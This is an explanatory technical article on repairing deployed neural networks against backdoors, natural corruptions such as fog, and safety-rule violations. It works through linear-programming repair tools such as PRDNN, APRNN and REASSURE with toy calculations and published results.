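# Repairing deployed neural networks against backdoors, natural corruptions and safety violations with few faulty samples

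## What it means to repair a trained network

Neural network repair changes a small part of a trained network, usually some of its internal numbers, to stop a particular kind of mistake while keeping the rest of the network's behaviour as it was. The need tends to arise after deployment, when somebody notices inputs on which the network goes wrong and training a new one from scratch is too slow or impossible. Work on the problem comes from software engineering, computer security and formal verification (the study of how to prove that a program meets its requirements). Much of it concerns image classifiers and small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

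A faulty sample is any input on which the deployed network gives a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers often assume that the operator has only between one and a hundred faulty samples to work from. The repair set consists of the faulty samples given to the repair method and their correct outputs.

### From pixels to a decision

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score, called a logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. Many networks also convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which preserves their order. The network computes the logits by passing the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a non-linear function to each result. Training sets the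 weights and biases, which together form the network's parameters.

Dividing the network into two parts is useful for repair. The early layers form the feature extractor g, which turns the input into a list of features, and the last layers form the classifier head h, which turns those features into logits, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). A repair can change the features g extracts from a faulty sample or how h classifies them.

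The non-linear function is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive, and it then passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero. Inputs that activate the same neurons form a linear region, on which the whole network behaves as one linear function. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives a toy network with one input x between −1 and 2, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output. Only the first neuron is active between −1 and 0. Only the second is active between 0 and 1, where the output is −x. The second and third are both active between 1 and 2, where the output is a constant −1.

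Doubling the weight that connects x to the third neuron changes the output in the last region to a new line, x − 1, as one would expect. But the third neuron also switches on earlier, at 0.5 instead of 1, so the last region now covers half of the neighbouring one. At x = 0.75, the output moves from −0.75 to −0.25, although the third neuron previously had no influence there. Sotoudeh and Thakur identify this double role of the weights, which set both the lines and the boundaries between regions, as the key reason why solving directly for a repair quickly becomes infeasible.

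### Three kinds of failure

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in a network, and its trigger is the input pattern that activates it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors in a detector of US traffic signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training data, each with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. They trained separate networks for a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Depending on the sticker, the network labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it only on ordinary images would have had little reason to suspect it. The attack also worked outside the dataset.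 When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Natural corruption occurs when ordinary causes such as fog, blur, noise or a change of brightness degrade an input, without any attacker. In an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, a network that recognises handwritten digits is 96.5% accurate on clean images but only 20% accurate on foggy ones. Random guessing would be about 10% accurate.

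The third kind of failure is a breach of a safety property, a rule stating which outputs are allowed for every input in a given region. For example, a collision-avoidance network might take the relative position and speed of another aircraft and recommend a manoeuvre. One sensible rule is that it must never recommend a turn towards an intruder within a certain distance. Another, used as an example in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is that it must output "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is beyond a given distance and slower than a given speed. An input that breaks such a rule is called a counterexample. A search program can look for counterexamples before one occurs in flight, but the rule covers infinitely many situations, so correcting the counterexamples found so far does not ensure that the network obeys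 the rule in the rest.

### The repair problem

One formal statement accommodates stickers, fog and flight rules alike. A specification consists of a set of inputs X and a set of allowed outputs Y, and a network satisfies it when f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For a classifier that must answer "stop", Y is the set of outputs in which the logit for "stop" is at least as high as every other logit. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, then write repair as an optimisation problem over the new parameters θ′, with f′ standing for the network that has them:

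minimise J(θ′) subject to f′(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

The constraint requires that the failure be gone. The function J represents everything the operator wants to keep, and Boetius and colleagues mention two common choices for it: the loss that the network was originally trained to minimise, and the distance between the new and old parameters. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which borrows repair techniques to make networks forget data, states the same two aims in terms of predictions. The network should give the right answer on every faulty sample, and its answers on all other data should change as little as possible.

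Papers disagree on what counts as a nearby network. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) seeks the smallest possible patch, to limit the effect on the original performance. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) argues that a minimal change in the weights does not guarantee that the network keeps its performance over the whole input space, and it minimises the original loss instead. The objection seems right, since a slight change to one weight can alter the outputs for many inputs. But computing the original loss requires the original data, which the operator may not have.

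*Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) compares networks by their behaviour, defining the distance between two networks as the probability that they give different answers to the same input. Its experiments approximate this with the difference in accuracy, which loses information. Suppose a repaired network gets 30 test images right that it used to get wrong, and 30 wrong that it used to get right. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the two networks disagree on at least 60 images. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) therefore separately tracks how often the new network fails where the old one succeeded. It gives the example of a doctor who is used to a diagnostic model's mistakes and may not catch new ones.

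In practice, many methods relax the strict constraint. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, accept a repair when the violation rate falls below a chosen threshold and accuracy on clean data drops by no more than a chosen tolerance.

### Points, regions and distributions

How ambitious a repair is depends mostly on the set X. In point repair the specification covers finitely many single inputs, each with its own allowed outputs:

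f′(xᵢ) ∈ Yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

Fifty stickered stop signs, each with the requirement that the answer be "stop", make a specification of this sort. Region repair covers every input in a continuous region, most often a box that gives each coordinate k of the input a lower limit lₖ and an upper limit uₖ:

f′(x) ∈ Y for every x with lₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ uₖ in all coordinates k

A flight rule fits this form because its thresholds for distance and speed are the sides of a box. If the lower and upper limits are equal in every coordinate, the box is a single point.

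Distribution-level repair aims at the whole population of inputs that fail for the same reason, including those that nobody has collected. You and colleagues define the correctness of a model as its expected share of right answers over a future, unknown distribution of data. Restricting that distribution to one cause of failure, and calling it D, gives the target

P(f′ assigns x to its true class y) ≥ 1 − ε, with (x, y) ~ D

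where ε is the share of remaining errors that the operator can tolerate. For the backdoor, D contains every traffic sign that might one day carry the sticker, paired with its real meaning. For fog it contains every digit in every density of fog.

An operator can write down a finite list or a box, so a method can in principle prove that the repaired network meets the specification. A repair that comes with such a proof is called a provable repair. The proof is much harder for a box than for a list, because it has to rule out a violation at infinitely many inputs. Ma and colleagues note that deciding this exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases). No one can write down D, so the best available evidence about it is a sample, and a guarantee over fifty sampled images does not extend to other images from D.

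Even a specification with infinitely many inputs does not necessarily cover much of D. Sotoudeh and Thakur take a clean image of a digit and its foggy version and consider all the images on the straight line between them, each with a different amount of fog. A repair over that line corrects the network on infinitely many images, but they all show the same handwritten digit, so the repair may not help with a newly written one.

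### Why an operator would repair instead of retraining

Sotoudeh and Thakur list several obstacles to the obvious alternative, which is to add the faulty samples to the training data and retrain. The original data may be unavailable because they are private medical records or valuable intellectual property, because they were lost, or because privacy rules required the company to delete them. They say that training even SqueezeNet, an image classifier with only 727,626 parameters, takes days or weeks. Retraining can also change the network's behaviour on any input, so it may introduce new faults while removing the known ones. An operator who bought a backdoored network from an untrustworthy supplier never held the training data, and retraining on the supplier's poisoned images would plant the backdoor again.

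Fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small new dataset, avoids most of the computation of full retraining. But the network is more likely to forget what it learned from the original data, and this risk matters here because the new dataset is so small. Ma and colleagues, for instance, limit their backdoor repairs to 50 triggered images, about 0.1% of the size of the training set, arguing that an operator will rarely have many.

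Repair is useful mainly when the operator lacks the data to retrain or fine-tune the whole model. When those data are available, retraining or fine-tuning may work better. You et al. compared 16 methods on ordinary misclassifications, and those that retrain or fine-tune the whole model on selected or augmented data corrected more errors than those that edit single layers or neurons.

Repair requires full access to the network's architecture and weights, which rules out a model that a supplier offers only as an online service. Point repair also requires the correct output for each faulty sample. This is usually easy to get, since a person can look at a stickered stop sign and say what it is, and a safety property itself defines the allowed outputs. Some methods also need clean data, meaning ordinary inputs with correct labels, to preserve the rest of the network's behaviour. Others, such as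 that of Sun and colleagues, need a clean network to compare with the faulty one when looking for the neurons behind a backdoor, but an operator who already has a clean network may not need to repair the faulty one.

### How to measure a repair

The most direct measure of a repair is the share of the specification that the repaired network satisfies. If the specification consists of 50 images and the network gets 49 of them right, the share is 98%. A region of inputs counts as satisfied only if the network gives an allowed output for every input in it. A provable method must reach 100% whenever it reports success.

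Accuracy loss is how much a repair lowers accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Measuring it requires a test set, and some networks have none available. Ma and colleagues point out that the training and test data for ACAS Xu, the standard benchmark for collision avoidance, are not public.

The generalisation rate is the share of held-out inputs of the same failure type that the repaired network handles correctly. It is the usual estimate of a repair's success at the level of the distribution. Held-out inputs are those the repair method had no access to, which is worth checking because You and colleagues criticise earlier work for using part of the test set in the repair. The rate should also be compared with the network's accuracy on the same type of input before repair. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, one unrepaired digit classifier was right on 23.2% of foggy digits and 94.2% of digits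 with a dotted line drawn across them, so a generalisation rate of 94% would be a large improvement for fog but no improvement for dotted lines.

For backdoors, most researchers report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Sun and colleagues leave out inputs that truly belong to that class, because labeling them correctly would otherwise count as a successful attack. For example, if the attacker's class is "speed limit" and there are 100 stickered stop signs and 10 stickered speed-limit signs, a network that labels every sign correctly would have an attack success rate of about 9% without the exclusion.

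Even with the exclusion, a low attack success rate does not mean that the network classifies triggered inputs correctly. The detector that Gu and colleagues attacked distinguishes stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Suppose an operator tests two repairs of it on 100 stickered stop signs, with these invented results:

| | Labelled speed limit | Labelled stop | Labelled warning | Attack success rate | Generalisation rate |
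|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 94 | 4 | 2 | 94% | 4% |
| Repair A | 3 | 41 | 56 | 3% | 41% |
| Repair B | 3 | 92 | 5 | 3% | 92% |

The two repairs have the same attack success rate. After repair A, however, the network still misclassifies 59 of the 100 stop signs, and a car that mistakes a stop sign for a warning sign may well drive on. Repair A does help somewhat, because the attacker no longer controls which mistake occurs. Ma and colleagues therefore set correct classification of triggered images as the goal of repair, and note that this is a stronger requirement than stopping the network from predicting the attacker's class.

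*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, has a summary score for each of these goals. Its defence effectiveness rate is the fall in attack success rate minus any accuracy loss, plus one, all divided by two, so a defence with no effect scores 0.5. Its robust improvement rate uses the same formula but replaces the fall in attack success rate with the gain in correctly classified triggered inputs. If neither repair in the table reduces accuracy, both have a defence effectiveness rate of 0.955, but their robust improvement rates are 0.685 for A and 0.94 for B. In the benchmark's results, the share of triggered images assigned to a wrong class other than the attacker's target was smallest on a dataset with 10 classes and largest on one with 200, which suggests that the gap between the two goals widens with the number of classes.

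## Solving for the smallest weight change that fixes given inputs

The most direct approach to point repair is to write the required output for each faulty sample as an inequality and solve for the change in the weights. This works well if the inequalities are linear in the change, because the problem is then a linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

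An edit to the last layer of a classifier meets this condition, because each logit is a weighted sum of features plus a bias, and the features of a faulty sample stay the same when only the last layer changes. An edit to a hidden layer is harder, because it can switch neurons on or off in that layer and in every layer after it. In the toy network of Sotoudeh and Thakur, the second hidden neuron computes ReLU(x) and the third computes ReLU(x − 1), and for inputs between 0 and 2 the output is the third minus the second. At x = 0.75, the third neuron stays off until the weight into it passes 4/3, and below that value the weight has no effect on the output. Doubling the weight, as in the earlier example, switches the neuron on.

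A large network has thousands of such switches, and each one multiplies the number of possible combinations. Repairing even a single hidden layer is NP-hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method, built on a verification program, had repaired a small collision-avoidance network on only three inputs after running for a few days.

### Splitting the network into two channels

Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, avoids the switches by replacing the network with two copies of it, called the activation channel and the value channel. The activation channel runs as before but is used only to record which neurons are active for the current input. The value channel produces the output. Each of its neurons passes its input on if the matching neuron in the activation channel is active and otherwise outputs zero, whatever the sign of its own input. As long as both channels have the same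 weights, the combined network gives the same outputs as the original.

PRDNN then edits one layer of the value channel and leaves the activation channel alone, so every input keeps the active neurons it had before the repair. Leaving out the biases, the output for an input x is a chain of multiplications:

f′(x) = W_L D_{L−1} … W_{j+1} D_j (W_j + Δ) v

Here W_j is the weight matrix of the edited layer j, Δ is the change to it, and v is the layer's input. Each D is a matrix of zeros and ones that marks the active neurons. For a given x, everything except Δ is a known constant, so the output is linear in Δ. PRDNN edits only one layer because changing two at once would multiply their changes together and make the expression quadratic.

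The same idea works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. The activation channel computes tanh, and the value channel uses the tangent line to tanh at the activation channel's input. The line meets the curve at that input, so the two channels still give the same output before the edit.

### The linear program, worked through

For each faulty sample, PRDNN computes the current output f(x) and the Jacobian J, a table of derivatives with one row for each output and one column for each weight in the edited layer. An entry gives the rate at which one output moves when one weight moves. Derivatives normally describe only small changes, but because the value channel is linear in Δ, the following holds for changes of any size, with Δ written as a single list of numbers:

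f′(x) = f(x) + JΔ

The specification supplies the inequalities. If a nine-class classifier must classify an image as "fox squirrel", the logit for that class must be at least as high as each of the other eight, which gives eight inequalities per image. The solver then looks for the smallest Δ that satisfies the inequalities from all the samples. "Smallest" can mean the smallest sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm) or the smallest maximum change (the ℓ∞ norm). Absolute values are not linear, so the standard method is to add an unknown s for each weight, with s ≥ Δ and s ≥ −Δ, and minimise the sum of the s values.

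In the toy network, the output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x into the three hidden neurons, and Δ₄ the change to the third neuron's bias. The Jacobians then give

f′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

f′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The requirement at 0.5 forces Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. Setting Δ₂ to 0.6 also lowers the output at 1.5 by 0.9, to −1.9, so Δ₃ and Δ₄ together have to raise it by 1.7. Each unit of Δ₃ raises it by 1.5 and each unit of Δ₄ by only 1, so the ℓ₁ solution uses Δ₃ alone. The result is Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.133, with outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2. The ℓ∞ solution would use both Δ₃ and Δ₄, each at 0.68.

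The ℓ₁ solution would not work in an ordinary network, which lacks the second channel. It sets the weight into the third neuron to about 2.133, so that neuron would be on at x = 0.5. The neuron would add 0.067 to the output, bringing it to −0.733 and violating the specification. In the two-channel network, the neuron stays off at x = 0.5 because the activation channel keeps the old weight.

The separation can make the network's output jump, which checking only the two repaired points would not show. Just below x = 1 the repaired output is close to −1.6, and just above it is about −0.47, because the third neuron suddenly contributes 1.13 instead of starting from zero. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, but a two-channel network can jump at any boundary between linear regions, so two nearly identical inputs may get very different outputs after a repair.

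### What the guarantee covers

If the solver finds a solution, the repaired network satisfies the specification on every listed input, and no smaller change to that layer of the value channel would do so. If it finds that the inequalities contradict each other, this proves that no edit to that layer can work. A failed run of gradient descent does not prove this, since the operator may only have chosen a poor learning rate. The program has one column for each weight in the layer and a few rows for each sample, so the procedure runs in polynomial time.

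Both halves of the guarantee apply only to the chosen layer and the two-channel design. A proof that no repair exists for layer 5 does not rule out a repair of layer 6, or a repair of layer 5 in the ordinary network, where an edit could move a faulty sample into a different linear region. "Smallest" refers to the weight change, so it does not guarantee a small accuracy loss.

### Repairing SqueezeNet on hard photographs

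Sotoudeh and Thakur tested point repair on SqueezeNet, reduced to nine of its classes. The repair images came from Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong. One shows a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet labels a sea lion with 99% confidence. The collection has 752 images for the nine classes. Before repair, the network classified 18.6% of them correctly, so for about 140 images the repair only had to preserve the correct label. The network's accuracy on ordinary images of these classes was 93.6%.

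PRDNN and two settings of ordinary fine-tuning all corrected every image in each repair set. The table compares the fine-tuning results with PRDNN's results for whichever layer's repair reduced accuracy least.

| Images in repair set | Accuracy loss, PRDNN (points) | Time, PRDNN | Accuracy loss, fine-tuning (points) | Time, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 min 39 s | 8.2 and 10.2 | 9 and 5 min |
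| 200 | 1.1 | 2 min 51 s | 9.6 and 9.6 | 27 and 12 min |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4 min 45 s | 11.1 and 13.8 | 69 and 34 min |
| 752 | 5.3 | 8 min 28 s | 13.4 and 15.4 | 153 and 82 min |

PRDNN clearly forgets less than fine-tuning here, but the comparison is biased in its favor in two ways. First, an operator does not know in advance which layer will lose the least accuracy, and trying all ten eligible layers one after another took 4 hours and 10 minutes with 752 images, longer than either fine-tuning run. Second, choosing the best layer requires clean test images, and Sotoudeh and Thakur chose it with the same 500 or so images on which they report the accuracy loss. An operator can skip the search by following their rule of thumb and editing one of the later layers, where they found the loss to be consistently lower.

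They also tried a gentler form of fine-tuning that changes one layer, penalises large edits and stops when accuracy on a held-out quarter of the repair set begins to fall. This did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but the network classified at most 28% of the repair images correctly.

Sotoudeh and Thakur do not give a generalisation rate for this experiment because the photographs are hard to classify for many unrelated reasons, so they could not assemble a held-out set with the same type of failure. They do give a rate for their tests on foggy digits.

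### Keeping the ordinary architecture

A two-channel network is awkward to deploy. A simple implementation stores twice as many weights, although a careful one stores only the original network and the one edited layer. The network also runs more slowly. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) timed a small digit classifier on 10,000 images and measured 0.2 seconds for the original network and 0.35 seconds after a PRDNN repair. Software written for ordinary networks, including most verification programs, may not work with the two-channel design.

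Their own tool, APRNN, returns an ordinary network with the same layers and connections, so it has no activation channel to freeze. Instead, it adds inequalities that require each neuron from the edited layer onwards to stay on or stay off for each repair sample. While those inequalities hold, the output for each sample is again linear in the weight changes, so a linear program can find them. The boundaries between linear regions may move, as long as they don't cross a repair sample.

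Like PRDNN, APRNN edits the weights of one layer, but it can also adjust the biases in that layer and every later one. A bias is added to a neuron's input, so no two unknowns are multiplied together as long as the later weights stay fixed. Tao and colleagues call this simple in hindsight and say it improves the repairs in practice.

The toy network shows how much it can matter. At x = 0.5 the third neuron must now stay off, which gives the extra inequality

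0.5(1 + Δ₃) − 1 + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The earlier solution violates it. If only the same four parameters can change, the smallest solution becomes Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1, and the total change rises from 1.73 to 1.9. But if the output bias can also change, lowering it by 0.3 and raising the weight into the third neuron by 0.733 is enough. The outputs at the two points are again −0.8 and −0.2. The total change is only 1.03, and the function has no jump.

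Tao and colleagues applied APRNN to two image classifiers, ResNet152 with 60.2 million parameters and VGG19 with 143.7 million. For each network, they built two repair sets of 50 misclassified images. One set came from Natural Adversarial Examples. The other came from ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially degraded photographs, and used images with fog at the third of five density levels. The repairs edited a layer near the end of the network.

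| Network | Repair set | Time | Accuracy loss (points) | Gain at other fog densities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | Hard photographs | 49 min | 1.33 | – |
| VGG19 | Hard photographs | 61 min | 0.72 | – |
| ResNet152 | Fog | 44 min | 1.32 | 19 |
| VGG19 | Fog | 32 min | 0.02 | 23 |

All four repairs got all 50 images right. The team's reimplementation of PRDNN for graphics processors ran out of memory on all four. The accuracy loss is small compared with the networks' starting accuracy of 78.3% (ResNet152) and 72.4% (VGG19). The size of the test set, 50,000 images, makes this figure more reliable than the one for SqueezeNet.

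The gains in the last column need more caution because Tao and colleagues measured them on the same 50 photographs with thinner or thicker fog, so they are no evidence about new photographs. They do show that the repair carries over to other fog levels, which the guarantee does not ensure, since even a lookup table would satisfy it. Tao and colleagues built such a table for a digit classifier. It stores the repair images with their correct answers and overrides the network whenever one of them comes up. The table took less than a second to build and did not reduce accuracy, but it corrected no other images.

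APRNN works best with piecewise linear activation functions. Hardswish, a smoother relative of ReLU, is linear only for inputs below −3 or above 3, so APRNN has to push every relevant neuron out of the curved middle part for every repair sample. After repairs with 100 foggy digits, a small Hardswish network lost 25.3 points of accuracy on clean digits. A network with GELU, the activation function in many language models, lost 42.2 points, which makes the repair useless in practice even though it comes with a proof. A ReLU network of similar size lost 1.3 points in a comparable test.

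### Why more samples can leave no solution

Each new sample adds inequalities to the program, so the set of acceptable weight changes can only shrink or stay the same. The smallest acceptable change can therefore only grow or stay the same, and the set may eventually become empty.

According to Tao and colleagues, PRDNN and APRNN can always repair a single sample, but PRDNN cannot always repair three at once. Their example is a toy network with one input, whose output is a constant 0.5 for inputs above 2. The specification requires an output of at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3, and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three points are in the same linear region, and PRDNN keeps them there, so the repaired outputs must lie on a straight line. The middle output is therefore the average of the outer two, which is at most 0.45, and no choice of weights in any layer of the value channel can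 raise it to 0.5.

An ordinary network can satisfy this specification by bending its output between the samples. APRNN normally holds each sample to the on/off pattern it has in the original network, and with that setting it fails too. But the operator can assign a sample the pattern of another input, which Tao and colleagues call a reference point. They give the sample at 2.5 the pattern of the input 1.5, where one of the hidden neurons is off, and APRNN then finds a repair. A repair is easy to construct by hand. That hidden neuron computes ReLU(x − 2) and enters the output with weight −0.5. Lowering its bias from −2 to −2.7 moves the bend past x = 2.5, and lowering the output bias by 0.35 brings the three outputs to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5.

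Because of this flexibility, a failure of APRNN is less conclusive than a failure of PRDNN. When APRNN finds no solution, it has ruled out only repairs with the on/off patterns that the operator chose. Another choice might work, but there are far too many to try them all. APRNN also has more inequalities to satisfy for each sample, because it needs one for every neuron whose state it holds constant, as well as those for the output.

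Real networks have many more weights than the toy, which delays the problem. If the rows of all the Jacobians are linearly independent, the solver can change every output of every sample separately, so the PRDNN program always has a solution. Independence is impossible once there are more rows than weights in the layer, and it can fail earlier if the samples produce similar features at the edited layer. In the extreme case, if two images with different correct answers produce the same features and on/off patterns, no edit from that layer onwards can separate them.

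SqueezeNet reached this limit somewhere between 400 and 752 images. With up to 400 images, PRDNN found a repair for each of the ten layers. With 752, it found repairs for seven layers, ran out of time on one, and proved that the other two had none. An operator who reaches the limit can try another layer or drop some of the samples. Sotoudeh and Thakur also suggest repairing several layers in turn, but leave this to future work.

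### Later methods from the same group

*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) removed the requirement that each neuron keep a chosen state. Its tool, PREPARED, gives every neuron's output a lower and an upper limit and treats these limits as further unknowns in the linear program. For a ReLU neuron, the upper limit must be at least zero and at least the upper limit on the neuron's input, which is exact whether the neuron is on or off. The lower limit is a constant fraction, between 0 and 1, of the lower limit on the input. This lower limit is always safe but often lower than necessary, so the program can miss a repair that exists. As in APRNN, only one layer's weights can change, along with the biases from that layer onwards.

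The main benefit is for region repair, where APRNN must list every corner of the region and PRDNN every linear region inside it. Tao and Thakur took 423 problems from the benchmarks of a 2022 verification competition, each consisting of a network and a property that it violates. PREPARED solved all 423 within a limit of ten minutes per problem. APRNN combined with a verifier solved 117, and a verifier combined with DL2, a training method that penalises violations, solved 185. Tao and Thakur improvised both combinations as baselines because they knew of no efficient existing method for the task.

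In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur returned to single inputs. Their tool, ProGrad, lets the specification constrain the gradient of the output, which measures how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the gradient is a product of weights in which only one layer is unknown, so it is linear in the weight change for the same reason that APRNN's outputs are.

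ProGrad can be used to correct which parts of an input a classifier relies on. In one example, ResNet152 correctly labels a photograph of a stingray, and a heat map computed from the gradients is centred on the animal. When random noise is added to the photograph, the network labels it "coral reef" and the heat map shifts away from the animal. ProGrad edits the weights so that the heat map for the noisy image matches the original one exactly. Tao and Thakur also apply the method to the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. In one example, a Llama 3 model had classified a positive film review as negative. After ProGrad brought its attention pattern over the words close to that of a larger model, it classified the review correctly.

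## Why a fix for one input often fails on the next

Linear-programming repair changes weights that the network uses for every input, so correcting the answer for one photograph can change the answer for another. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2022) introduces REASSURE, a tool designed to prevent this. It keeps the original weights and adds a patch network that changes the output only in and just around the linear region containing the faulty sample.

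### A patch for one linear region

The inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, one for each hidden neuron, define the linear region. The patch starts from a linear correction p(x) = Cx + d. Solving a linear program gives the C and d that minimize the largest correction in the region while ensuring that f(x) + p(x) meets the specification throughout it.

The patch also needs a way to detect whether an input is in the region. For each of the n inequalities it computes

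rᵢ(x) = ReLU(γ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x) + 1) − ReLU(γ(bᵢ − aᵢ·x))

This equals 1 when the inequality holds and falls in a straight line to 0 as the violation grows to 1/γ, where γ is a large number that the operator chooses. The patch combines the results into s(x) = ReLU(r₁ + … + rₙ − n + 1), which is 1 inside the region and drops to 0 a short way outside it. A last step uses s to switch the correction on and off:

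f′(x) = f(x) + ReLU(p(x) + K s(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K s(x) − K)

K is a constant at least as large as any correction p could make to any input. If s(x) = 1, the two K terms cancel and the patch adds p(x). If s(x) = 0, both ReLUs output zero and the network behaves as before.

In the toy network of Sotoudeh and Thakur, the output at x = 0.5 is −x and must be changed to a value between −1 and −0.8. One solution is the patch p(x) = 0.8x − 0.8, which changes the output to −0.8 − 0.2x and so meets the requirement everywhere between x = 0 and x = 1. With γ = 10, the patch adds nothing below x = −0.1 or above x = 1.1, so the other faulty point, x = 1.5, keeps its wrong output of −1.

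Fu and Li prove that the repaired network is correct on the faulty input (soundness) and that a patch exists for any faulty input (completeness). For a classifier, a patch always exists because adding a large enough constant to the correct class's logit throughout the region works. They also prove that outputs away from the region do not change. The repaired function stays continuous, without the jumps that a two-channel network can have.

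Tao and colleagues dispute that REASSURE is sound when there are several faulty inputs. If two of them lie in the same region and have conflicting requirements, REASSURE returns an incorrect network instead of reporting that it cannot repair both. Repairs can also fail when two neighbouring regions have different requirements, because the patches overlap at the shared boundary and the output there may violate both requirements.

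### Why the patch behaves like a lookup table

A repair that changes the network only within one region of inputs cannot correct faults outside it. It does correct undiscovered faults inside the region, which Fu and Li count as automatic generalisation. How much this helps depends on how many other faulty inputs the region contains, and for images there may be none. In a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, two images share a region only if each of the 200 neurons is active for both or inactive for both. It is therefore unsurprising that REASSURE, like a plain lookup table, produced no gain on unseen foggy digits when Tao and colleagues tested it.

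REASSURE's lookup table also takes a lot of memory and computation. That digit classifier has 89,610 parameters and takes images of only 784 pixels, yet REASSURE adds 164,851 parameters for every region it repairs. When Tao and colleagues repaired 500 regions of a deeper classifier, the network grew from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million, and evaluating a single image took a minute and 8 GB of graphics memory.

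Fu and Li reply that a patch can take its input from an intermediate layer instead of the pixels, so that it covers every image whose features fall in the same region of feature space. Fewer neurons remain after that layer, so fewer have to match for two images to fall in the same region, and two foggy digits that differ in most pixels may still have similar features. They say only that this could cover similar inputs, and they leave it to future work. They did patch an ImageNet classifier in feature space, but they measured its performance only on the repaired images and ordinary validation images, which doesn't show whether the patch corrects unseen images with a similar fault.

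A larger region also weakens the protection for other inputs, since it may contain correctly classified images of another class. If the patch comes just before a linear head, no switches remain after it, and the whole feature space is one region. The patch then amounts to editing the last layer, which can affect every input.

### The smallest edit in a linear head

Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and a linear head. Let v be the features of an input, and let w be the gap weights, meaning the weights for A minus the weights for B. Ignoring the biases, the network answers A when the logit gap w·v is positive. Suppose a faulty sample belongs to A but has a negative gap, which has to rise by m. The repair looks for the shortest change Δ to the gap weights with Δ·v ≥ m. Any part of Δ at right angles to v would make the change longer without raising the gap, so the solution points along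 v:

Δ = m v / ‖v‖²

The gap of another input, with features v′, then changes by

Δ·v′ = m (v·v′) / ‖v‖²

In this formula, the change in the gap for v′ depends on how large its features are and how closely they align with those of the repaired sample. The formula does not include the correct answer for v′, so this holds whether v′ is a second faulty sample of class A or a correctly classified input of class B.

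Suppose the gap weights are (−0.28, −0.04) and the faulty sample has features (3, 4). Its gap is −1.0 and must rise by 1.5, so the smallest edit to the weights is 1.5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.18, 0.24). A second faulty sample of class A has features (4, −3). Its inner product with the first sample's features is 12 − 12 = 0, so the edit leaves its gap unchanged and the network still misclassifies it. A correctly classified input of class B has features (0, 5) and a gap of −0.2. Its inner product with the first sample's features is 20, so the edit raises its gap by 1.2 to +1.0, and the network misclassifies it.

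The original features do not make the three inputs inseparable. Gap weights of (2, −1) would give gaps of 2, 11 and −5, all on the correct side. The repair missed such a solution because its objective mentioned only one input. Here is what the smallest edit becomes when the problem includes more of them, with a required gap of at least 0.5 for a faulty sample and at most −0.2 for the correct input:

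| Inputs in the repair problem | New gap weights | Gap at (3, 4), should be positive | Gap at (4, −3), should be positive | Gap at (0, 5), should be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | (−0.28, −0.04) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| First faulty sample | (−0.10, 0.20) | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both faulty samples | (0.14, 0.02) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| First faulty sample and the correct input | (0.22, −0.04) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

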